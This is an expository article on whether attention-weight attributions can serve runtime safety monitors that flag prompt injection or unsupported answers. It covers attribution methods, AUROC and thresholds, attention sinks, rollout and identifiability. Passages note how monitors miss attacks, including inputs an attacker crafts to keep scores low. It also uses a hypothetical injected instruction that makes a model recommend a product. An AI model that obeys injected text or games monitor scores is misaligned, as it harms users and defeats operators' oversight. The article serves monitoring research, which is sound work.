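# When cheap attention-based attributions can be trusted for runtime safety monitoring

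## Attention weights, attributions and runtime monitors

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, computes attention weights whenever it processes text. Each weight is the share of attention that one piece of text receives when the model updates its representation of another. Since the model has to compute these weights anyway, researchers often use them to estimate, with little extra computation, which parts of a prompt an output depends on. The same weights can feed a runtime monitor, which scores a deployed model as it runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor might look for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or for answers that the supplied documents do not support.

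### Inside an attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer. In language models based on it, components called attention heads update each token's vector using information from that token and the tokens before it.

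From every token's vector a head computes three shorter ones, by multiplying with matrices learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each available token j, and divides by the square root of the key's length dₖ:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

Without the division, longer vectors would produce larger scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave training with almost no gradient to work with. The head then turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

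aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

These aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, and for a given token i they sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight therefore depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score is unchanged. Tokens after token i get a score of minus infinity, and therefore a weight of zero.

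Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The 2017 model had 8 heads in each layer and stacks of 6 layers; GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers. Heads in the same layer do not interact. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that each head multiplies its result rᵢ by its own output matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of these products. They describe a head as moving information between tokens, and point out that the attention weights determine where it reads from, while the separate value and output matrices determine what it reads there and what it writes at the destination.

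What the heads write goes into the residual stream, a running sum that every token position carries through the network. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the state after the last of L layers as

h⁽ᴸ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + Σₗ (a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the token's starting vector, a⁽ˡ⁾ the combined output of the attention heads in layer l, and m⁽ˡ⁾ the output of a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final state. One consequence matters for everything that follows. After the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents only the token that stands there, because earlier heads have added material from other positions. A weight in layer 20 is a share given to a position and to whatever has accumulated at it.

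### Three families of attribution

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input x′. For a language model, F is typically the log-probability of the model's response, and the parts may be tokens, sentences or whole documents.

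"Contributed" has a causal sense here. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. An earlier paper, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes this contributive attribution from corroborative attribution, which means finding passages that support a statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and asserts something false as a result, the sentence contributed to the assertion without corroborating it.

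Attention-derived methods compress the attention weights into one score for each part of the prompt. Every head assigns a weight to each pair of response and prompt tokens, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 weights per pair. The simplest summary adds up the weights on a sentence's tokens, then averages over response tokens, heads and layers. Attention rollout is meant to trace information through the layers. It averages the heads within each layer into one matrix A⁽ˡ⁾, averages that matrix with the identity matrix I, which represents what the residual stream carries over unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the formula as the product of (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2. For example, if half of token C's attention goes to B in layer 2, and half of B's went to A in layer 1, each step counts for a quarter after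 averaging with I, so this route adds one sixteenth to A's score.

Gradient methods build on the plain gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output F changes when the input feature xᵢ changes slightly. Each token is a vector of features, so a common token score is the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of setting that feature to zero.

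Both go wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Between baseline and input the output climbs from 0 to 1, so x plainly matters, but the climb is over by x = 1 and the slope at x = 2 is zero. The plain gradient gives x no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

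IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x the full change of 1. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Leave-one-out removes a single part i and records the loss in log-probability:

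φᵢ = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without part i)

Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of deleting part of the input. For a question with two possible answers, Chlenski and colleagues record the change in log-odds between them. This requires only output probabilities, so it works through a commercial interface that reveals them. However, leave-one-out misses the importance of redundant text. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one leaves the answer intact, and both score near zero.

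Random ablation removes many parts at once. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) drops a random subset of the sentences, records the probability of the original response on a logit scale, and repeats this with other subsets. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. If two sentences are redundant, each is missing from about half the ablated contexts, where the other can affect the response, so both get some credit. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, which reduces the number of runs needed. One example uses 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences.

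Each of these numbers depends on choices about how to compute it. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients splits the credit evenly between x₁ and x₂, while with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂. Both answers are correct for their baselines. Perturbation results similarly depend on whether one deletes a sentence, replaces it with a placeholder or blocks attention to it, because the model may react differently each time.

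### What they cost on a prompt of 100 sentences

Suppose a model has answered a question about a text of 100 sentences, and an operator wants a score for each sentence. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass carries derivatives from the output back to the input.

| Method | Computation beyond the original run |
|---|---|
| Average attention, attention rollout | No further pass |
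| Plain gradient, gradient times input | About one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Random ablation with a linear fit | A few dozen forward passes |
| Leave-one-out | 100 forward passes |

The first row assumes that the software stores the attention weights. Fast implementations often do not, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry could recompute the ones they needed in less than half the time of a forward pass.

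Approximations have reduced the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines cached intermediate results, hierarchical attribution and smaller proxy models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all leave-one-out values to an error proportional to ε with on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, regardless of the prompt's length or the number of parts. The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that the higher-order effects of partly suppressing tokens must fade fast enough. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor. Perturbation therefore still takes repeated runs for every output, which might be practical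 for investigating an incident but hardly for each of millions of routine requests.

### Monitors, thresholds and AUROC

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. They instead use hidden-state probes, small classifiers that read the activations the monitored model has already produced. A monitor based on attention weights is appealing for the same reason.

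Either kind of monitor gives each case a score s and raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold τ. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that do.

A monitor could score a retrieved web page by the share of attention that falls on it. In a hypothetical test, four pages containing an injected instruction score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless pages score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 catches three of the four attacks and flags one of the five harmless pages, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positives but catches only half the attacks.

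AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such a monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a good one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five harmless cases, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The attack therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

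A different monitor could reach the same AUROC of 0.80 by scoring one harmless page above all four attacks and the other four harmless pages below them. At any threshold high enough to avoid flagging a harmless page, it would miss every attack, whereas the original monitor catches two. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports true positive rates at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found several families of jailbreak with a high AUROC but low detection at a 5% threshold.

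### Explaining, alarming and clearing

Suppose one of the 100 sentences tells the model to recommend a certain product, the model recommends it, and 40% of the attention falls on that sentence. An operator could use this number in three ways.

One use is to explain the output, as in the claim that the model recommended the product because of that sentence. This is a causal claim, and the evidence for it comes from interventions, such as removing the sentence and checking whether the recommendation disappears. Researchers call scores faithful if, over many prompts, they predict what happens when parts of the input change. A high AUROC cannot establish faithfulness, because a score can be reliably higher in bad cases without tracking what caused them.

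Attention concentrated on a single sentence can also be used to raise an alarm, on the grounds that this pattern is more common when something has gone wrong. A correlation is enough for this purpose, provided that it holds up on new cases. Testing it requires labelled examples that were not used to build the monitor or choose its threshold, drawn from traffic like that of the deployed system. A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, since many harmless answers also depend on a single sentence. Gao divides claims about a monitor into levels. If a score ranks held-out cases well, the information is accessible in the model's internals. To show that reading the internals adds something, the score must also beat a monitor that uses only the visible text at the same moment. A valid alarm policy also requires a threshold fixed in advance, enough bad cases to test it on, and a false-alarm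 rate measured in the unit that matters to the operator, such as a whole task. Gao treats whether acting on the alarms does any good as a separate causal question.

The remaining use is to clear an output without further review when its score is low. Production systems make this decision all the time. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that flags a request if its probe score is above an upper threshold, lets it through if the score is below a lower one, and sends only the cases in between to a larger model. The cascade could send fewer than 10% of cases to the larger model and still miss fewer attacks than that model did alone.

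To judge whether a low score is enough to clear an output, an operator has to examine the cases that raised no alarm. In the example with nine web pages, a threshold of 0.55 raises no alarm on five pages, and one of those five contains an attack. In real traffic, that share would also depend on how common attacks are. The operator needs to know the miss rate for every kind of failure that clearance is meant to rule out, including kinds missing from the test set and inputs that an attacker has written to keep the score low.

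## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

An attention map invites a short inference: the model gave this token much of its attention, so this token drove the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, observed that many papers on language models relied on this inference, openly or not, and knew of no earlier work that had formally tested it. For a transformer, it needs four premises:

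1. The value vectors that a head adds up are similar in length and push the output in similar directions, so that the weights decide which token counts most.
2. A position in a late layer still represents the token that stands there.
3. Heads matter about equally, so it is fair to average their weights.
4. Influence has no sign: a token with more attention gives the output more support.

None of these holds in general. Researchers have devised scores that address one or two of them at a time, usually with some extra computation.

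### Two tokens and three rankings

Take a single head that reads from two tokens, A and B. Let v be a token's push, meaning the amount that its value vector would add to the log-odds of the response if the token had all the attention. A has a weight of 0.9 and a push of 0.1. B has a weight of 0.1 and a push of 2.0. The head's output is

y = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29

Token A's attention weight is nine times token B's. A token can also be scored by its term in the sum, aⱼvⱼ, which is its contribution with the attention weights held fixed. B scores higher on this measure, at 0.20 compared with 0.09 for A.

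Leave-one-out gives yet another answer, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1 again. Without A, all the attention goes to B and the output rises to 2.0. Without B, it all goes to A and the output falls to 0.1. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0.29 − 2.0 = −1.71 for A and 0.29 − 0.1 = +0.19 for B. A suppresses the output even though its own push is positive, since it occupies attention that would otherwise go to a token with a much stronger push. For any single head,

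φⱼ = y − (y − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ) = aⱼ(vⱼ − y) / (1 − aⱼ)

so a token supports the output only if its push exceeds the head's current output.

Suppose B belongs to an injected instruction and A to the harmless text around it. An operator who trusted the attention weights would blame A, and deleting A would make the injected response more likely. The contribution score correctly identifies B, but it doesn't show that deleting A would have this effect.

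In a long prompt most attention weights are small, so φⱼ is close to aⱼ(vⱼ − y). A token whose vⱼ is below the average y still gets a negative φⱼ and counts as a suppressor. Deleting text from a real prompt also changes the vectors and attention scores of all later tokens, which this calculation leaves out.

### Value vectors of unequal length

A head's value and output matrices together turn a token's current vector xⱼ into

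f(xⱼ) = (xⱼWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

The constant bⱽ is part of the value step. The head's output is the sum of the vectors aᵢⱼf(xⱼ), so a token with a large weight and a very short f(xⱼ) adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed scoring each token by the length of its weighted vector, which gives norm-weighted attention:

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

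They tested how much the correction matters in BERT, a 12-layer language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 excerpts from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The lengths also varied systematically. If the variation in an average head had been random, the weights alone would often have been a tolerable guide. BERT marks the end of each passage with a separator token, and the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Heads that gave the separator a large weight tended to give it a short vector, and its contribution was small.

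Common words showed a similar pattern. Across the vocabulary, rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but their attention weights had almost no relation to rarity (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of frequent, uninformative words through vector length, which an attention map does not show.

Norm-weighted attention ranks B above A in the example. It needs only the value vectors and a matrix multiplication, with no backward pass, so it is attractive for a monitor. However, it ignores direction. If B's push were −2.0, B's score would still be 0.20, although the head's output would now be −0.11. A long vector may also affect an aspect of the text unrelated to the response under investigation.

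### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of attention sinks and found them in language, image and multimodal models. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token. The review reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, this token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

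A widely discussed explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that head. If the weight goes to a token with a short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers need attention sinks, based on tasks in which the output depends on a trigger.

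The more attention the sink takes, the smaller every other token's share becomes. This is harder to notice than an irrelevant token at the top of the ranking, which is easy to recognise and discard. Suppose a retrieved web page gets 40% of the attention that does not go to the sink. Its raw share is 21% if the sink takes 47%, but 8% if the sink takes 80%. A monitor with a 15% threshold would raise an alarm in the first case but not the second, although the page's attention relative to the rest of the prompt is the same. Leaving the sink out and rescaling the other weights solves this.

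A sink can still affect a head's output by taking attention away from other tokens. If token A in the example were a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a push of exactly zero, the head's output would be 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, all from B. Without the sink, B would get all the attention and the output would be 2.0, ten times as large. Su and colleagues describe a family of methods that deliberately keep the sinks when compressing a model's stored record of earlier tokens.

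Some sinks also have long value vectors. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, scored each position i in a text of T tokens by the average attention it receives from later positions:

sᵢ = (1 / (T − i)) Σᵤ₌ᵢᵀ aᵤᵢ

Binkowski and colleagues used these scores to train a detector of false answers, and found that it relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. The highest-scoring position was almost always in the prompt, while lower-ranked ones were often in the generated answer. They do not conclude that these sinks cause errors, and the pattern did not hold in every layer. Still, a rule that ignores every heavily attended token would discard some that contribute a lot.

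Changes to the architecture can remove most of the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each head:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate can now reduce a head's output to near zero when it would add nothing useful, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb its attention. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models also performed somewhat better on standard benchmarks.

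Attention maps from a gated model look cleaner but are not necessarily more faithful. A head whose gate is almost shut contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to, and the attention weights don't show whether the gate is shut. In an ordinary transformer, heavy attention to the first token is at least a sign that a head is idle. A monitor for a gated model would need to read the gates as well as the attention weights.

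### Positions that no longer stand for their tokens

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how strongly BERT's layers mix the content of different positions. For the vector eⱼ at position j in a given layer, they took the derivative with respect to each input token xᵢ and computed that token's share of the total:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

On 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own at 30% of positions.

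The same experiments also gave reasons not to overstate the problem. An even split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so 10.7% is about six times an even share. Brunner and colleagues could also identify 93% of the original tokens from the vectors in the last layer, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest match. A position can evidently keep a recognisable trace of its own token while drawing most of its content from other positions.

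Most of the information mixed into a position came from nearby positions. This should make mixing less harmful to a monitor that adds up attention over whole sentences or documents, because much of the mixing stays within the unit being scored. But if a model gathered the content of an injected sentence at a line break outside it, a late head could retrieve the instruction from there, and the attention would be counted toward the line break instead of the sentence.

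Forcing heads to concentrate on fewer tokens does not make attention weights a better guide to influence. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister, Lazov and colleagues trained text classifiers whose attention could be exactly zero for some positions. They measured how widely each internal vector drew on the input, on a scale from 0 (a single token) to 1 (all tokens equally). Their transformers scored between 0.46 and 0.76, with sparse attention only slightly lower than ordinary attention. The sparser the attention, the less it agreed with the measured importance of the input tokens. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models responded by spreading information over other positions. Jain and Wallace had found that, in older architectures, attention agreed much better with other measures of importance when the encoder processed each word separately, so that information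 from different words did not mix before the attention step.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced two scores, attention rollout and attention flow, that trace the mixing of information between tokens back to the input.

Each entry Rᵢⱼ of the rollout matrix R adds up the products of the weights along all routes from input token j to position i. Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that can pass from i to j:

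Fᵢⱼ = max (total flow from i to j), with 0 ≤ flow ≤ capacity on every edge and inflow = outflow at every intermediate position

Rollout multiplies the attention weights along a route, so its value shrinks with each step, while flow is limited only by the smallest weight. For a route with two steps of weight one quarter each, rollout gives one sixteenth and flow gives one quarter.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". Above the third layer, the raw weights were almost uniform. Rollout and flow gave high scores to the nouns that could determine the verb, including misleading ones such as "cabinets", and their scores matched the effects of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did. Flow was more reliable than rollout but is impractical for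 long inputs, because its computation grows with d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens, compared with dn² for rollout. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, these are roughly 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10⁷.

Both scores assume that tokens combine in proportion to the attention weights, and both inherit the errors of those weights. Rollout has a further weakness that grows with depth. As it multiplies more matrices, the rows of the product become alike, until every position has nearly the same attribution. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

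κ(R) = ½ maxᵢₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

κ is 1 when two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 when all rows are identical. In transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, κ was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth. The nearly identical rows were not uniform, so rollout still ranked the inputs, but the ranking was practically the same for every position. A monitor can't use rollout to trace which sentence of the prompt led to which sentence of the answer unless the rows differ.

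This convergence need not reflect anything in the network. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found an average coefficient of 0.0022 over 512 images for the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model. The model must still represent the patches of an image differently, because its representations support tasks such as labelling individual pixels. Taken literally, however, the coefficient would mean that it represents every patch in nearly the same way. Rola concludes that the differences must survive because of the parts that rollout omits, namely the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation steps and the true weight of the residual stream, which rollout fixes at one half.

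Neither Rola nor Biccari and colleagues tested decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The results are probably worse for these models. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow favour early tokens in them, and the effect can be strong. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it in the product stays there. Suppose every other token gives it 46.7% of its attention in every layer, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured without gates. After averaging with the identity matrix, each layer moves 23.35% of the remaining share to the first token. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together hold about 0.02%. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token before applying either score to a decoder.

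### Unequal heads and opposite effects

For the position i at which the model predicts the next token, the mean and the maximum over H heads in each of L layers are

meanⱼ = (1 / LH) Σₗ Σₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾

maxⱼ = maxₗ,ₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾

Averaging across heads counts a weight of 0.5 the same in every head, however much that head affects the output. Suppose that nine heads each give token A a weight of 0.5 and write almost nothing to the residual stream, while a tenth gives token B a weight of 0.9 and determines the answer. The mean is 0.45 for A and 0.09 for B. Taking the maximum instead ranks B first, with 0.9 against 0.5, but the maximum can just as easily come from an unimportant head. If one of the nine heads gave A a weight of 0.95, A would rank first again. Rollout and flow, as Abnar and Zuidema applied them, average the heads within each layer and so have the same problem as the mean. Learning a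 weight for each head from measured ablations removes the assumption that all heads count equally.

Even in the right heads, an attention weight does not show whether a token made the output more or less likely. Suppose a system prompt forbids the model to recommend a certain product, and the model recommends it anyway. The prohibition may have received a lot of attention and still have lowered the probability of the recommendation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticised rollout for adding up contributions that should cancel, and pointed out that it gives the same result whichever output is being explained. In a language model, the rollout scores at a given position are identical for "yes" and "no" as the next token, so they describe what the model read but not which of the two answers that text favoured.

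To bring in the output, the same researchers used gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen output y with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and then average over heads:

Ā = meanₕ ((∂y/∂A ⊙ A)⁺)

They combine the layers by starting with R = I and repeatedly replacing R with R + ĀR. A head that barely affects y has small derivatives, so it contributes little. The derivative also reflects the length and direction of the value vectors and what the later layers do with them. In the two-token example, the derivative equals the push, 0.1 for A and 2.0 for B, so the products of attention weight and derivative are 0.09 and 0.20.

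The method still treats attention weights as independent. It estimates the effect of raising A's weight while B's stays the same, which the softmax does not allow, so it misses A's suppressing effect. Setting negative products to zero also hides direct suppression, because a token that makes the response less likely gets the same score as one that has no effect. The gradients also require a backward pass for each output being investigated, so the extra computation is no longer negligible.

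The table applies each method to the two tokens. It assumes that the head writes to a third token, which gives itself no weight.

| Score | A | B | Premise it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.90 | 0.10 | None | All four |
| Max attention | 0.90 | 0.10 | Equal heads, in part | Idle heads with large weights; the other three premises |
| Rollout, flow | 0.45 | 0.05 | Positions stand for their tokens | Value vectors, heads, signs |
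| Norm-weighted attention | 0.09 | 0.20 | Value vectors of similar length | Direction, signs, mixing in earlier layers |
| Attention times gradient | 0.09 | 0.20 | Similar value vectors, equal heads; mixing, in part | Suppression, competition for attention |
| Leave-one-out | −1.71 | +0.19 | All four, by measurement | Redundant text, cost |

### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can produce the same output, so knowing exactly what a head wrote does not always justify the weights in its attention map. Suppose three tokens have pushes of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token receives 80% of the attention in the first case and 20% in the second, but later parts of the model receive the same output from this head.

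Brunner and colleagues proved that, in long texts, different attention weights can generally produce the same output. If the vectors f(xⱼ) of all n tokens are the rows of a matrix T, a head's output at one position is aT, where a is the row of attention weights. The value vectors have only dᵥ entries, so T has rank at most dᵥ. When n is greater than dᵥ + 1, there are therefore nonzero rows ã whose entries sum to zero and for which ãT = 0. Adding a small multiple of ã to a leaves the output unchanged. The new weights still sum to 1, and because softmax weights are always positive, a small enough change keeps them positive. The weights can change this way in at least n − dᵥ − 1 independent directions. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions.

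Brunner and colleagues describe attention weights as not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them. Jain and Wallace had earlier constructed an example in an older, recurrent model. The model rated a film review as negative, with a score of 0.01, and its attention centred on the word "waste". They found different weights that emphasised "was" and left the score at 0.01.

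The model's queries and keys produce exactly one set of weights for a given prompt, so the proof does not make the observed weights arbitrary. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, and shows that the size of the key vectors also affects identifiability. An alarm needs only a correlation, so it may not matter that other weights would have had the same effect. It does matter for an explanation, because one that attributes the output to a token having 80% of the attention is wrong if 20% would have done equally well.

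Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Their effective attention subtracts from A its projection onto the rows that T maps to zero:

A⊥ = A − Proj(A)

In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. Effective attention lacked the peak that raw attention had on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found by measuring vector lengths. However, effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, called efficient attention, which makes the weights identifiable again and keeps them positive and summing to 1.

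## How closely attention scores agree with gradient and perturbation methods

Attention weights can track influence well in practice even if they can differ from it in principle. Researchers usually test this by scoring the same text with attention and with a gradient or perturbation method, then correlating the two lists of scores. In recurrent networks, they found weak to moderate agreement. A large comparison on recent language models found almost no agreement, partly because of how it treated the sign of an effect.

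### Rank correlation and r²

Kendall's τ compares rankings. It takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the two methods order 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

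The squared Pearson correlation, r², uses the scores themselves:

r² = [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)]² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It is the share of the variation in one list that a straight line fitted to the other can account for.

The two measures, τ and r², can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that deleting each of five sentences changes the log-odds of an answer by 3.00, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and that the sentences receive attention of 0.60, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13. The one sentence that matters receives the most attention, but the other four are ranked in reverse order. Four of the ten pairs are in the same order and six are not, so τ is −0.2, while r² is 0.99. Here r² is more useful to an operator looking for the decisive sentence, but it depends almost entirely on that sentence, so a high value is little evidence that attention ranks the others well.

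Rankings of tiny effects are also hard to reproduce. When Chlenski and colleagues ran the same ablations twice on GPT-4o, the results had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 but a rank correlation of 0.869, because the order of the many near-zero effects changed.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace trained text classifiers and question-answering models, each with a single attention layer. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, so each word's vector depended on the words around it before the attention layer weighted it. Others used convolutions, or processed each word separately and took an attention-weighted average.

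For every test text, they ranked the words by attention, by the absolute value of the gradient, and by how much deleting each word changed the output probabilities. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients reflect a word's content but not its effect on the weights. The table gives the mean τ for some of their tasks, with a range where it differed between classes.

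| Task | Recurrent: gradient | Recurrent: leave-one-out | Averaging: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
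| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 69% of pairs in the same order. This is clearly better than chance, but far too low to treat the rankings as interchangeable.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words, whose order is arbitrary, could lower τ, but they gave two reasons to doubt that this explained the result. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, although the same noise should have affected them. Agreement was also much higher in the averaging models. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention might agree with the other methods on the few most important words, and called the question of how high a correlation should be "admittedly subjective".

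In their other experiments, they shuffled a trained model's attention weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Shuffling often had little effect on the output, even when one word had a large weight, and the search often found very different weights. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in their notes strongly indicated the diagnosis, and shifting attention from those words changed the prediction.

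In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether it ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how an encoder had already mixed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the final classification step. Their models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, and used a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder, or no encoder.

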